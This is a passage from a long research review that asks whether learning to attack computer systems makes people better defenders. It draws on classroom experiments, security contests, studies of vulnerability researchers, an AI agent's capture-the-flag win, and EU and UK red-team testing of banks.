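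The experiment was too small to show whether the courses were equally good. Based on Mink's figures, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.9 points in favour of the defence course to 1.7 points in favour of the attack course. An advantage of 1.7 points would be an improvement of about 30%, which would matter to any teacher. To have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.41 points, Mink would have needed around 400 students in each course, but he had about 21.

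Most of the attack course's lead came from students with more prior knowledge, while beginners in the two courses scored almost the same. Mink considers whether attack training might suit advanced students and defence training beginners. That is plausible, since someone still learning to use Linux may get little out of exploiting it, but the p-value for this pattern was 0.489, so the data hardly support it.

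Students took a knowledge test before and after each course, and those in the attack course improved more. Their average score rose by 43.85%, against 27.88% for the defence course, which meant they gained about three points more on a 41-point test. Mink did not check whether this difference was statistically significant. Several questions were about how attacks work, such as how someone floods a server with half-open connections, and students who had spent three days practising attacks might be expected to answer those well. On the practical test, which was closer to a defender's job, the attack students had almost no advantage.

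Some of the attack course's advantage may also have come from the order of the courses. The defence course ran first, and its virtual machines crashed and filled up the disks. Lectures started late, exercises were cut short, and sometimes there was no time to discuss the solutions. When the attack course ran a week later, the lecturers knew how to avoid most of the delays and had practised their talks. They also knew that Mink expected the attack course to do better, which would tend to favour it, although he tried to limit this effect by having the same lecturer teach each topic in both courses.

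The students' methods differed more clearly than their scores. Mink used their notes and the computers' logs to reconstruct the order in which they had worked. The defence students tended to check early for weak passwords and unnecessary network services. The attack students more often began by looking for rootkits, and were quicker to notice a sniffer, a program that records network traffic. The defence students had practised searching for rootkits in their exercises, but generally left it until late. Mink suspects that the attack students had a better idea of what a real intruder would do. This somewhat supports the view that attacking teaches people where to look, but Mink arrived at the explanation after seeing the data, and the students who looked in better places did not find significantly more.

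The test also covered only one kind of defence, finding faults in a machine that somebody else has set up. Administrators need that skill, but programmers need to avoid creating the faults, and Mink did not ask anyone to write a secure program. A three-day course is also unlikely to produce the deep familiarity with attacks that Schneier wants from cipher designers. The experiment is better evidence about how to spend three days of an introductory course than about whether an experienced defender benefits from years of attacking.

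Mink ran the courses again in early 2008, in Mannheim and then in Aachen, after trying to make them more distinct. This time only the attack course used password crackers, while the defence course spent longer on password policies. He also sent the students another questionnaire some weeks later, offering chocolate and the chance to win a USB stick, and nearly all of them replied. He warned that the changes meant the new data could not be compared with the 2007 data. Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, report "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". Mink had used the same word for the 2007 results, which were not significant, and a tendency is weak evidence for designing a curriculum. He recommended only adding attack training to defence training, because people who learn to attack still have to learn the usual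 protective measures and where to apply them.

### Good defenders who could attack, and good attackers who could not defend

In *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos (2015) measured how well each of 75 students could both attack and defend. The students were in an introductory security class at New York University in 2013. Mink did not measure how well each student could attack.

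Each student first had a week to write a defence monitor, a small program that stands between a user and a file and enforces the owner's permissions. The owner could separately allow or forbid reading the file, overwriting its contents, and adding data to the end. These permissions can be tricky to enforce. For example, if a user who may overwrite but not add tries to write ten characters starting five characters before the end of the file, the monitor should let the first five through and block the rest. The monitor also had to run efficiently, so it could not reread the whole file before every operation.

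Once everyone had handed in a monitor, the students received copies of all of them and had another week to write programs that broke as many as possible. Of the 75 monitors, 61 worked well enough to use. After the instructor had discarded invalid attacks, 325 attack files from 68 students remained. A script ran every attack against every monitor, which made 325 × 61 = 19,825 trials. Each student then had two scores:

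attack score = monitors that the student broke ÷ 61

defence score = attackers who failed to break the student's monitor ÷ 68

Attack scores ranged from 23% to 92%. Students with good defence scores generally had good attack scores too, but many students who attacked well had written poor monitors. This is evidence that skill at attacking is not enough to defend well.

The successful attacks help explain this pattern. Some students had stored permissions in one place for the whole program instead of separately for each file. If a user opened two files at once, a permission meant for one would apply to both. Anyone who thought of opening two files could use a single attack against many monitors, and most students earned most of their attack score from one attack file. A defender needed more than one good idea to score well, because the monitor had to withstand every attack that 68 classmates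 came up with. The two tasks were therefore not equally difficult, which may explain part of the difference between attackers and defenders.

General programming skill probably also explains part of it. Hooshangi and colleagues noticed that students who stored the permissions correctly also avoided simple mistakes elsewhere. A student who is careful about where a program keeps its data will write a better monitor and more easily spot where a classmate was careless. Such a student could be good at both tasks even if neither skill contributed to the other.

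The students who broke their own monitors had typically written very poor ones, and their attacks on other students' monitors were the weakest in the class. Unlike the designers Schneier warned about, they could break their own work, but mainly because it had so many flaws. They had also seen everyone else's code by then, so some may have taken the idea for the attack from a classmate's solution.

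Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that teachers might help students more by emphasising defence than attack. The data cannot establish this, as they partly acknowledge in saying that they have not proved causation. Every student did both tasks and wrote the monitor before starting to attack, so attack practice could not have improved anyone's monitor. The instructor could have tested whether it helps by asking for a second monitor afterwards, ideally from a class in which only half the students had done the attack assignment.

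### Build It, Break It, Fix It

Capture-the-flag contests are a popular way to train, but most do not involve writing a secure program. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that does. Teams spend about two weeks writing a program to a given specification, and score points for correct features and speed. They then spend another two weeks looking for faults in one another's programs, with access to the source code. Teams must submit a test case demonstrating each fault, and a security fault is worth four times as many points as an ordinary one. Finally, the builders can win back some of their lost points by fixing the faults.

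The researchers ran three contests in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all. In the first, teams wrote a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system. In the second, they wrote a cash machine and a bank that had to communicate safely while an attacker controlled the connection between them. In the third, they wrote a database that several users shared under different permissions. Most contestants had just finished a series of online security courses, and on average they had programmed for more than nine years. They were therefore closer to working programmers than Mink's students were.

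The best-known result concerns programming languages. Teams that used C or C++, which allow buffer overflows, scored better in the building phase, mainly because their programs were faster. But programs in memory-safe, statically typed languages such as Java and Go were 11 times less likely to have a reported security flaw. In a statically typed language, the compiler checks what kind of data each variable holds before the program runs.

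That number compares odds, not percentages. Of the 21 programs in C or C++, 17 had a security flaw. That is about 80%, or odds of roughly 4 to 1, so odds 11 times lower would mean a flaw in about 27% of the other programs. The estimate is also very uncertain, with only 21 C and C++ programs and a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 50. Memory errors clearly caused some of the difference, because only the C and C++ programs had security flaws that made them crash. But all seven C and C++ programs in the cash machine contest had security flaws, and none of those flaws was a crash, so memory safety would not have prevented them.

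Even with these reservations, the result is relevant to whether every defender needs offensive knowledge. A team could choose Java because its members liked it and be protected from buffer overflows without having heard of them. Many of the best teams similarly relied on specialists' existing work to protect their data. One cash machine team sent all its messages over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites use, so rival teams would have had to break a widely used encryption library to get in. Another used NaCl, a library that gives programmers simple commands to "box" and "unbox" a secret and few chances to make a dangerous choice.

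The weaker teams left out encryption, generated keys or other values that were not random enough, or encrypted messages without checking whether anyone had altered them. In the database contest, no library could handle the main task, so teams had to work out the permissions themselves. Many made mistakes when one user passed a right on to another. For example, if Alice let Bob read her data, Bob let Carol read it, and Alice then withdrew Bob's permission, Carol could still read the data in many of the programs. The specification did not cover such cases, and a programmer with the security mindset would have been more likely to think of them.

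Daniel Votipka and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make*, examined 94 submissions to the contest and the 866 exploits that teams had submitted against them, and spent six months classifying the vulnerabilities by hand. They distinguished between teams that had not attempted a necessary protection, teams that had attempted one but misunderstood how it worked, and teams that understood what to do but made a slip in the code. Slips were the least common, appearing in 21% of the submissions. Vulnerabilities caused by misunderstanding security concepts appeared in 78%.

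This is probably the best evidence from the contests that builders need to understand how attacks work. A programmer who doesn't know that an eavesdropper can record an encrypted message and send it again later may assume that encrypting everything is enough. But this doesn't show that programmers need to have carried out such an attack. Better libraries, clearer documentation or a good checklist might have prevented many of the errors, and the researchers draw lessons for all of these as well as for teaching. Most of the contestants had also recently taken courses on cryptography and software security, so being taught a concept was evidently not enough to make them apply it.

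Parker and colleagues found no sign that taking the online courses made a team's program safer. They suggest that the hands-on experience of the contest might succeed where lectures had not. That is plausible, but the contest did not test it. Like the students in New York, the teams finished building before they started breaking, and the researchers did not compare programs written before and after. The teams without the courses also included university students with less experience, so the two groups differed in more than the courses, which weakens the comparison.

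### What building does for attackers

The contests do provide some evidence on the opposite question, whether building systems helps people attack them. Teams whose own programs had passed the building phase found about four more security flaws in other teams' programs than teams without a qualifying program did. Parker and colleagues think this makes sense because building a system gives people insight into how a similar one could fail. The result also fits Miessler's argument that hacking depends on engineering knowledge.

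This evidence is limited. The confidence interval for the four extra flaws runs from 0.13 to 7.92, so the true advantage could be close to zero. Building had no statistically significant effect on a team's overall score for breaking, which also counted ordinary bugs. Of the 141 teams that took part in the breaking phase, 115 had qualified as builders, 18 had tried to build something and failed, and only 8 had not tried to build anything. The comparison was therefore largely between teams that could write a working program in two weeks and teams that couldn't. The first group would probably have been better at reading other people's code even if they had skipped the building phase.

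Team size had a clearer effect: teams found about 1.2 more security flaws on average for each extra member. About a quarter of the teams used automated analysis or fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to make it fail), but they did no better than teams that read the code and tried things by hand. The researchers point out that such tools mostly detect crashes and memory errors, while the flaws in these contests were more often mistakes of logic, like Carol's leftover permission. The tools available in 2016 could not determine what a permission was supposed to mean, but since the arrival of language models it is much less certain that automated tools in general have this limitation.

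In the repair phase, builders received test cases that demonstrated the faults in their own programs, but their repairs dealt with only 23% of the accepted reports in the first contest, 38% in the second and 45% in the third. In a sample of teams from the third contest, 38% had fixed every vulnerability and another 38% had fixed none. The organisers had changed the prizes to reward repairs by lower-ranked teams, but this made no detectable difference. Many teams had presumably passed their course or lost any hope of winning, so they had little reason to spend time on repairs even when they knew what was wrong.

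A better experiment could reuse most of the contest's setup. Every team would build a program, and the organisers would then randomly assign each team to spend a week either breaking other programs or studying how to write secure ones. Every team would then build a second, different program, and a separate group would attack these programs. Random assignment would spread good programmers across both conditions, and using a new program would show whether the teams had learned something general or only how to avoid the flaws they had just seen. With 156 teams instead of 42 students, the organisers could detect a smaller effect than Mink could, though still not one as small as the difference he measured.

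### Attack lessons as motivation

Some advocates of attack training base their case on motivation rather than skill. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) assesses attack and defence teaching using several frameworks for cybersecurity education and concludes that both teach the same core concepts. It recommends teaching attack techniques because, it argues, they produce resilient professionals who keep learning throughout their careers. On this argument, defenders could learn the core concepts without attacking, but would find attacking a more engaging way to learn them.

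Mink similarly says that one hole is enough to prove a system insecure, so students who attack get a definite success, while defenders may never be sure they have finished. After his courses, 36% of the attack students considered their own computers insecure, compared with 14% of the defence students. Attack practice may have made students more realistic about their security, or it may only have made them more worried.

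Researchers have tried teaching attacks to people who do not intend to work in security. *Effecting mobile security awareness and interest in cybersecurity* (Poe and Chattopadhyay, 2024) describes an experiment in which middle and high school pupils learned about mobile phone security through hacks presented in an app. In 2023 another group built a training platform on which ordinary computer users exploit common vulnerabilities and then get advice on protecting themselves. A trial with 34 people had promising results for their motivation to follow their organisations' security policies.

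The size of any effect is hard to estimate from 34 people, and the users got the attack and the advice together, so the advice may explain part of the effect. People who want to be secure also don't always act on it. Before Mink's three-day courses, 85% of the students said that protecting their own system was important or very important to them, but only about 30% encrypted their data or email, installed security updates regularly or backed up their important files, even though they were interested enough in security to apply. To find out whether an attack lesson changes what people do, researchers would have to check participants' updates and backups some months later.

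## What studies of security researchers show about learning by attacking

Three-day courses and two-week contests cannot show what people learn from years of attacking, which is the experience Schneier asks of cipher designers. Vulnerability researchers, who look for unknown flaws in software as a job, for rewards or out of curiosity, have that much experience. Several teams have interviewed them or watched them work, and the resulting studies describe what experienced attackers know in more detail than a classroom experiment could. But the studies cannot easily separate what these researchers learned by attacking from what they learned elsewhere or were already good at.

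### How a vulnerability researcher works

A researcher looking for flaws in home routers must first decide which router to examine, and which of the many programs inside it. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, which describes a way for people and automated tools to find flaws at scale, makes this choice a deliberate step. A rule such as "check all input" does not help with the choice because it applies equally to every program. After choosing badly a few times, a researcher learns which kinds of code are worth examining. Defenders who lack the time to review everything also have to choose what to examine.

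The researcher then maps the places where outside input enters. These include the login page, and may also include software updates, settings files and messages between the router's own programs. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) describes people doing this kind of work on real programs. One of them noticed a function in a router's web server whose name suggested that the server took messages from other programs, and he realised that this might expose the server to anything able to send such a message. Mapping a system teaches people to look for all its entry points, including those the designers didn't recognise as entry points.

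The researcher next guesses which assumption might fail. A programmer may have assumed that names contain only letters, that the length written at the top of a file is correct, or that nobody will open two files at once. Some of the New York students made that last assumption when they wrote their monitors. Guessing gives a researcher practice at finding assumptions that are not yet in written rules, which list those that have already failed for somebody else.

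Researchers test their guesses about flaws and find that many are wrong. One man in Votipka's study suspected that a program could read a piece of memory before writing to it. He traced four routes through the function. Two wrote to the memory, and the other two returned an error code that made the program exit before the read. He found no flaw, but he learned what prevented one. He would have learned less from a rule about always writing to memory before reading it, because two of the routes were safe without writing to the memory.

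If a test succeeds, the researcher has to work out what an attacker could do with the flaw. A malformed message that crashes the router is a nuisance, but one that lets an attacker run programs on it endangers every device in the house. It also matters whether the attacker can send the message from anywhere or must already be on the home network. Checklists usually assign each type of flaw a single severity, and working through real cases teaches people how much severity can vary within a type.

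Tracing the root cause means working back from what went wrong to the decision that allowed it. In the login form example, the trace runs from O'Brien's error message, past the apostrophe, to the query that joined commands and data.

The researcher or someone else then reports the flaw. CERT/CC distinguishes finders from reporters and says that finders need not consider themselves hackers. Finders include system administrators who recognise a vulnerability while troubleshooting an error and open-source developers who notice that an ordinary bug affects security. Reporters have to convince a busy maintainer that the flaw is real, usually by giving steps to reproduce it. They may learn from the reply why the obvious fix would break something customers rely on.

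Finally, the researcher looks for variants, which are cases of the same mistake elsewhere. Django had two such injection flaws, first in column aliases and then in sorting. Anyone who had traced the first flaw to how Django handled names had good reason to check every other function that accepted names.

Much of this resembles ordinary debugging, in which programmers also form hypotheses, test them and trace causes. But a programmer usually starts from a failure that a user has reported, while a vulnerability researcher starts with a program that seems to work and has to imagine what somebody might deliberately do to it. Of the skills this work requires, ordinary programming is therefore least likely to teach choosing targets, mapping inputs and guessing at assumptions.

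### Hackers, testers and reverse engineers

In a 2018 study, Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 white-hat hackers and software testers. Testers examine software before its release, while white-hat hackers look for flaws afterwards, often for a reward, and report them. The two groups followed similar processes but got different results, which the researchers attributed largely to the hackers' wider experience and the security knowledge it had given them. This is evidence that experience of attacking helps testers in particular. It doesn't show that attacking is the only way for testers to get that knowledge, and the researchers recommended, among other things, giving them better security training.

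The later study was of 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code or help from its developers. All had at least three years' experience. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware (malicious software) and one did both. Each chose a program they had recently worked on and repeated the analysis while sharing their screen, which took 70 minutes on average. Votipka, who had six years' professional experience of reverse engineering, asked them to explain their decisions as they went.

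The participants typically began by listing the text and system functions that the program used, to get an overview. They then scanned the parts that looked promising for familiar patterns. One malware analyst saw the web addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing beside some commands for opening connections, and concluded that the program was checking for internet access, as he had seen other malware do. Once participants had a precise question, they usually ran the program under controlled conditions to answer it, then used the answer to guide further scanning. They read code line by line only when it was short or hard to run, and the researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines that way.

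Experience mattered most in deciding what to ignore. Fourteen of the 16 participants relied on it when choosing where to look, and 15 recognised possible flaws or malicious behaviour because they resembled something they had seen before. When nothing looked familiar, they used cruder methods, such as starting with the largest function. Some of this experience could be written down. One participant kept a prioritised list of iPhone functions that programmers tend to misuse, and a colleague could use it without having found any of the flaws behind it. A list is less help with an unfamiliar program, where someone has to notice that new code resembles an old mistake.

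The researchers were surprised to find that malware analysts, who are defenders, worked in much the same way as people hunting for vulnerabilities. The main difference was that vulnerability hunters concentrated on how a program managed memory, and malware analysts on its network connections. Someone good at one job could therefore probably learn the other fairly quickly. But the study is better evidence for the value of hands-on analysis than of hands-on attack, because both groups rely on skill at reading unfamiliar programs, and a malware analyst can acquire that by taking malware apart, without ever building an exploit.

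Votipka and colleagues excluded beginners and did not try to measure how well any of these methods worked. *RE-mind* (2022) recorded 39 novices and 33 experts as they analysed two unfamiliar programs, for a total of 16,325 minutes, or an average of nearly four hours per person. Comparing the two groups can show what experts do differently, but it is less useful for finding out whether practice made them experts, because people who are bad at reverse engineering may give it up before practising much.

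### The security mindset

Many security professionals would say that the most valuable thing attackers learn is the habit of noticing how things can be misused. In *The Security Mindset* (*Wired*, March 2008), Schneier describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card to send off with an address. The friend was surprised that a company would post live ants, but Schneier was struck that it would post them to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. When he learned about SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought it would be a better idea to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

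Schneier believes that engineers don't naturally think this way, because their job is to make things work, and that this explains much of the bad security in voting machines, medical devices and payment cards. He adds that people with the mindset need not exploit the vulnerabilities they notice. That is a much weaker requirement than the one he sets for cipher designers, who should have broken other people's ciphers. A designer who habitually asks how a product could fail, and then consults a specialist, would meet only the weaker requirement.

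He also suspects that the mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or even safecracking, though he has only speculated about how much of it is innate. He was therefore interested in a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had undergraduates write security reviews of everyday things, such as traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and she then considered how a thief could do the same. She recognized and understood the problem without technical knowledge or having to steal a car.

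*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), discusses failures that do no harm by themselves, as with the ants. It treats an interest in such failures as another part of the security mindset, because a clever attacker can sometimes combine several of them into something dangerous. An engineer with a deadline might reasonably leave them alone, but someone who has built attacks has probably used a few of them and may be less willing to.

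One objection is that there is little evidence for a single attitude that enables people to think like an attacker. Security work may instead draw on several attitudes, which suit different roles in designing, building and running a system. For example, a tester might need to enjoy breaking things, while an incident responder might need patience with incomplete records. If so, making everyone practise attacks to instil a single mindset would be a poor way to train either of them.

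Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the term. The researchers distinguished three habits in their answers: monitoring for anything odd, investigating whether it conceals a flaw, and evaluating how much the flaw matters in its wider setting. These habits develop in different ways, so a person could be strong in one and weak in another. Schneier's anecdotes are mostly about monitoring. A defender with a limited budget depends at least as much on evaluating, because someone who noticed every oddity but could not rank them would keep colleagues busy with trivial repairs.

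The study could not show whether people without the mindset defend systems any worse, because all its participants already believed they had it. Participants described pressure on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships, none of which earlier writing on the subject had mentioned. If the mindset is as hard to switch off as Schneier says ("we can't help it"), a manager might not want everyone on a team to acquire it.

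*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* reports on a study that compared 12 characteristics of 139 people in cybersecurity jobs with their superiors' ratings of their performance. Eagerness to learn had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at 0.32, followed by conscientiousness at 0.30, problem-solving at 0.29, error detection at 0.23 and emotional stability at 0.17. Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The study did not directly measure the mindset Schneier describes. The closest characteristic was error detection, which had the fourth-strongest correlation.

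Technical knowledge had no significant relationship with the ratings. This may only be because everyone needed a fair amount of it to be hired, and superiors may reward reliability as much as skill at defence. Another study in the same review found that military cybersecurity staff were more suspicious than other personnel, and that those with more years in the job were more suspicious than those with fewer. The work may make people suspicious, which would support the idea that experience forms the mindset, or more trusting people may leave the job.

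### Contests, practice platforms and bug bounties

Most people who learn to attack legally do so through capture-the-flag contests, practice platforms or bug bounties. A typical contest task is a program or website with a deliberate flaw. Players must exploit the flaw to reach a secret piece of text, the flag, which they submit for points, so they know at once whether they have succeeded. Common categories are web exploitation, cryptography, reverse engineering and memory corruption, such as buffer overflows. Practice platforms offer similar tasks all year, often with hints and published solutions. A beginner can test dozens of guesses in an evening without harming anyone.

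Unlike vulnerability researchers, contest players know that their target contains a flaw, and they rarely have to judge how serious it is or fix it. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its real products, are closer to professional work. A bounty hunter has to choose a target, may find nothing for weeks, and gets paid only if the report convinces the company. But the company's own engineers normally write the fix, so a successful bounty hunter could know a great deal about how systems fail and still have little experience of keeping one running.

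*Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2018) describes two courses at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that try to cover some of what contests leave out by having students make games instead of only playing them. In the introductory course, pairs of undergraduates learn common attacks, then build a capture-the-flag game around one vulnerability and divide the attack into levels that a newcomer can follow. Students who pass can take a second course, in which they write an interactive tutorial on securing a service such as a web server. The tutorial may end with automated attacks that test whether users have applied the protection properly.

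The university's incident response team tested ten of these games and tutorials in December 2017, and nine of the ten testers rated the educational value as high. Players at an open day filled in 41 questionnaires, rating the value as huge in five, high in 27 and medium in nine. Players most often said they had learned to use the Linux command line and offensive tools, but some mentioned securing a web server or understanding a particular vulnerability.

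The players probably found the games worthwhile, since they rated them well, but someone can enjoy breaking into a server for 40 minutes and still be unable to protect one. A teacher could test this directly by counting how many of the second course's automated attacks got past students who had played attack games and how many got past students who had not. Mink's three-day courses showed no clear benefit for defence, but many contest players practise for years.

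### When an AI agent does the searching

In 2016 the best automated hacking system from a US government competition played against human teams in the final of the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest and came last. *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) still held that finding flaws would need human intelligence "for the foreseeable future". AI agents have since become good enough to win some contests, and defenders also use them to search for flaws.

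In *STRIATUM-CTF*, Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) entered an agent in a live contest at Florida State University, where it finished first against more than 30 registered teams. It won by only ten points, and the researchers present the result as proof that such a win is possible, not that the agent is better than human experts. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model that much stronger models have since overtaken. It used the same kinds of tools as the reverse engineers in Votipka's study, including a debugger and a program that turns machine code back into readable code.

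The researchers also tested how much the agent depended on written advice. They gave it 15 challenges with four amounts of documentation, from 55 lines describing its tools to 4,147 lines of lessons, attack templates and other guidance, and ran each combination three times. It solved 77.8% of the challenges with the least documentation and 86.7% with the most, a difference that chance could easily explain. The agent could solve most challenges without the extra guidance by trying things and reading the results, much as a human player does.

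In one exception, the agent had to recover a PIN from small differences in a program's response time, as with the door lock whose program stops at the first wrong letter. Without the attack templates, the agent used a method that finds which inputs produce a given result but ignores timing, and it failed all six attempts. With the templates, it succeeded in three of six. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that written knowledge helped more here than further practice. Experimenting is a good way to learn only if the results hint at what to try next, and someone who has never heard of timing attacks may not think to measure response times.

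A student who gives a hacking challenge to an AI agent gets the flag in a few minutes but skips the guessing and testing that the challenge was meant to teach. The experts in Votipka's study recognised flaws because they remembered earlier cases. Students who let agents work through those cases may start professional jobs with an impressive contest record but few cases to remember. But an agent can also explain why an attempt failed, suggest a simpler exercise, or produce a new example of a flaw on request. Without an agent, many beginners would get stuck on the same challenge and give up.

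Contest results cannot show which effect is stronger, because they measure what a person and an agent achieve together. The same problem arose with older tools. Votipka and colleagues mention an improved decompiler, a program that translates machine code into a more readable language, which made both students and professionals significantly better at analysing malware while they were using it. To find out how agents affect learning, a teacher would have to let some students practise with an agent and others without, then ask them all to find and repair flaws in an unfamiliar program without one.

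Experience may also remain useful for checking the agent's work. One of the reverse engineers spent most of his time in a decompiler. Friends warned him that it made mistakes, but he was comfortable using it because he knew what kinds it made. When it showed him a loop that would never end, he suspected the decompiler, since programmers rarely write anything so odd. Agents make subtler errors. Hugglestone and colleagues' software automatically rejected commands with the wrong format, but it could not check whether a correctly formatted command made sense. In a contest, the flag confirms that an attack worked. A defender who receives an agent's report of a serious flaw may have no such confirmation, and has to reproduce the attack or know enough to judge whether the report is plausible.

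Teachers can also set work that requires more than submitting a flag. At Masaryk University's open day, the students who had built each game had to explain its rules to visitors and help those who got stuck. A student who had copied an agent's solution without understanding it would have found that difficult, especially when a visitor tried something the solution did not cover.

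## Records from deployed systems: attack testing and safer design

The people in those studies attacked systems to learn, to win contests or to earn rewards. Organisations also pay for attacks on their own systems, hoping to make them safer. They can also change how programmers build software, so that a whole class of flaw can no longer occur. Both approaches have public records, but most come from the regulators, agencies and companies that run the programmes, and hardly any include a comparison group.

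### How a threat-led test runs

A conventional penetration test usually examines one system, such as a bank's website, and produces a list of its weaknesses. In a red team exercise, the testers have a goal, such as reaching the payment system, and may fool employees as well as exploit software to achieve it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets detailed rules for testing financial firms, notes that conventional tests do not cover a targeted attack on a whole organisation.

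These rules supplement the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025 to more than 20,000 financial firms. Buuri (2026) explains in *DORA and TLPT testing*, a Bank of Finland lecture, that all of them must do basic testing, such as vulnerability assessments and source code reviews. Only the most significant firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. Certain banks must do this every three years, and the authorities had notified about 80 banking groups by March 2026, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), the summary of a seminar for officials and industry. The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank released in 2018 and later revised to match DORA (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*,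 2025).

A test begins with a letter from the authority. The bank appoints a small control team to manage the test and keep it secret from the blue team, the staff who defend the bank's systems, because defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual and make the result misleading. The control team has six months to propose which of the bank's functions the testers will target. An outside threat intelligence firm then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. It proposes scenarios, such as criminals taking over the computer of an IT consultant who works for the bank. The head of the control team chooses at least three, of which no more than one may be speculative.

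The testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a hint or an account inside the network. Real attackers would have more time, and the bank would learn little about its inner defences if the test stopped at the outer ones. Buuri warns that some testers wait too long to accept this help because they treat the project as a test of their own skill. If the blue team catches the testers, the control team tries to keep the remaining scenarios secret. If it can't, the testers may carry on openly while the blue team only records what it detects.

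After the attack, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the blue team delivers its own within ten. According to the ECB's *Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the blue team's report should include a timeline that matches its actions to the testers', and the root causes of the successful attacks. The testers and the blue team replay the attack together, then do "purple teaming", in which they explore the weaknesses found and anything the testers did not manage to try. The bank then submits a repair plan that names a root cause and someone responsible for each finding. Buuri estimates that the whole process takes 12 to 18 months.

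A European Commission regulation requires an external red team to know exploit development, among other skills. Its manager needs at least five years' experience of penetration and red team testing, and at least two other members need two years each. A bank may make exceptions if it takes steps to reduce the added risk. The regulation has no similar requirement for the blue team, which is supposed to learn by reconstructing the attack. EU regulators therefore expect hands-on knowledge from testers but not from every defender. Buuri adds that testers must become experts in IT before they become experts in testing, which is close to Miessler's view that hacking depends on engineering.

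### What testers found

The UK has run a similar programme, CBEST, for more than ten years. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports 469 "successful tactics" across 13 tests. A tactic here is a goal, such as getting into the network or moving from one machine to another. There are fewer than 20 kinds of tactic, so the Bank must be counting each time one succeeded, an average of about 36 per test.

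The testers mostly imitated hostile states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but they exploited largely ordinary weaknesses. Firms had not installed patches or had configured their systems inconsistently. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and on shared drives, and many accounts had more access than their users needed. Helpdesks helped callers without properly checking who they were. An administrator with a good checklist could have found most of these problems without attacking anything. However, testers usually take the easiest way in, so their success with basic weaknesses doesn't show that the firms had no subtler ones.

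The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in its contribution to the same report, calls lists of permitted software "much more effective" than lists of forbidden software. Ranum made the same argument 20 years earlier, but the Centre also supports attack testing.

CISA also publishes accounts of red team tests at American organisations. In 2022 a large infrastructure operator with a mature security programme detected nothing throughout a test, according to OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure*. The following year a federal agency failed to notice CISA's team for five months. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the team first got in through a known flaw in an unpatched web server, and that the agency's staff did not properly review security alerts each day. Scanning the web server would not have revealed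 the poor review of alerts, and only a simulated or real attack could show how long an intruder could stay.

The most informative case is a pair of tests that CISA ran at the same time, with nearly identical methods, on a government services organisation and a water utility. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), WaterISAC's summary for water companies, reports that the government services organisation never noticed the attack. The utility took 2, 10 and 20 minutes to isolate three computers whose users had fallen for fraudulent emails. The testers still took full control of both organisations' networks and read their staff email, so quick detection at the utility slowed the testers down but did not keep them out.

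*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes what went wrong at the first organisation. Its analysts received thousands of false alarms, and the software ranked many of these above the real ones. The analysts looked at some alerts that the testers had caused, but marked them as false because they could not work out who owned the system or what it was for. They also had no written procedure for passing on a problem, and tended to wait. At the utility, the defenders knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to disconnect a machine.

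In this account, knowing who owns a server, which is not offensive knowledge, mattered more than anything the analysts might have learned in a hacking course. But the account covers only two organisations, and they differed in sector and structure as well as in how they handled alerts. WaterISAC and Paganini do not compare how much the two staffs knew about attacking, and a difference in that knowledge could be part of the explanation.

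### Whether organisations repair what testers find

A test protects an organisation only if somebody acts on the results. The Bank of England warns that firms' quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and attributes recurring flaws to poor records of equipment, weak control of accounts and inadequate oversight of suppliers. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. The people who run the tests are making the same complaint that Ranum made about "penetrate and patch".

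The published results make it hard to tell how common the problem is. According to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), the UK regulators showed CBEST results only to participating firms before 2023. The public reports since then combine the firms' results without naming the firms or giving the proportion of findings they repaired. If the same weakness appears in two successive reports, one bank may have ignored it, or a different bank may have had it too. Readers could distinguish these cases if the regulators published how many of a firm's earlier findings a later team could still exploit.

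A test can even add a weakness. In another CISA exercise, the red team got in through a web shell, a page that lets someone run commands on a server. According to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the shell came from an earlier third-party security assessment. EU rules now require testers to remove such tools when they finish, and the ECB asks the blue team to report anything the testers left behind.

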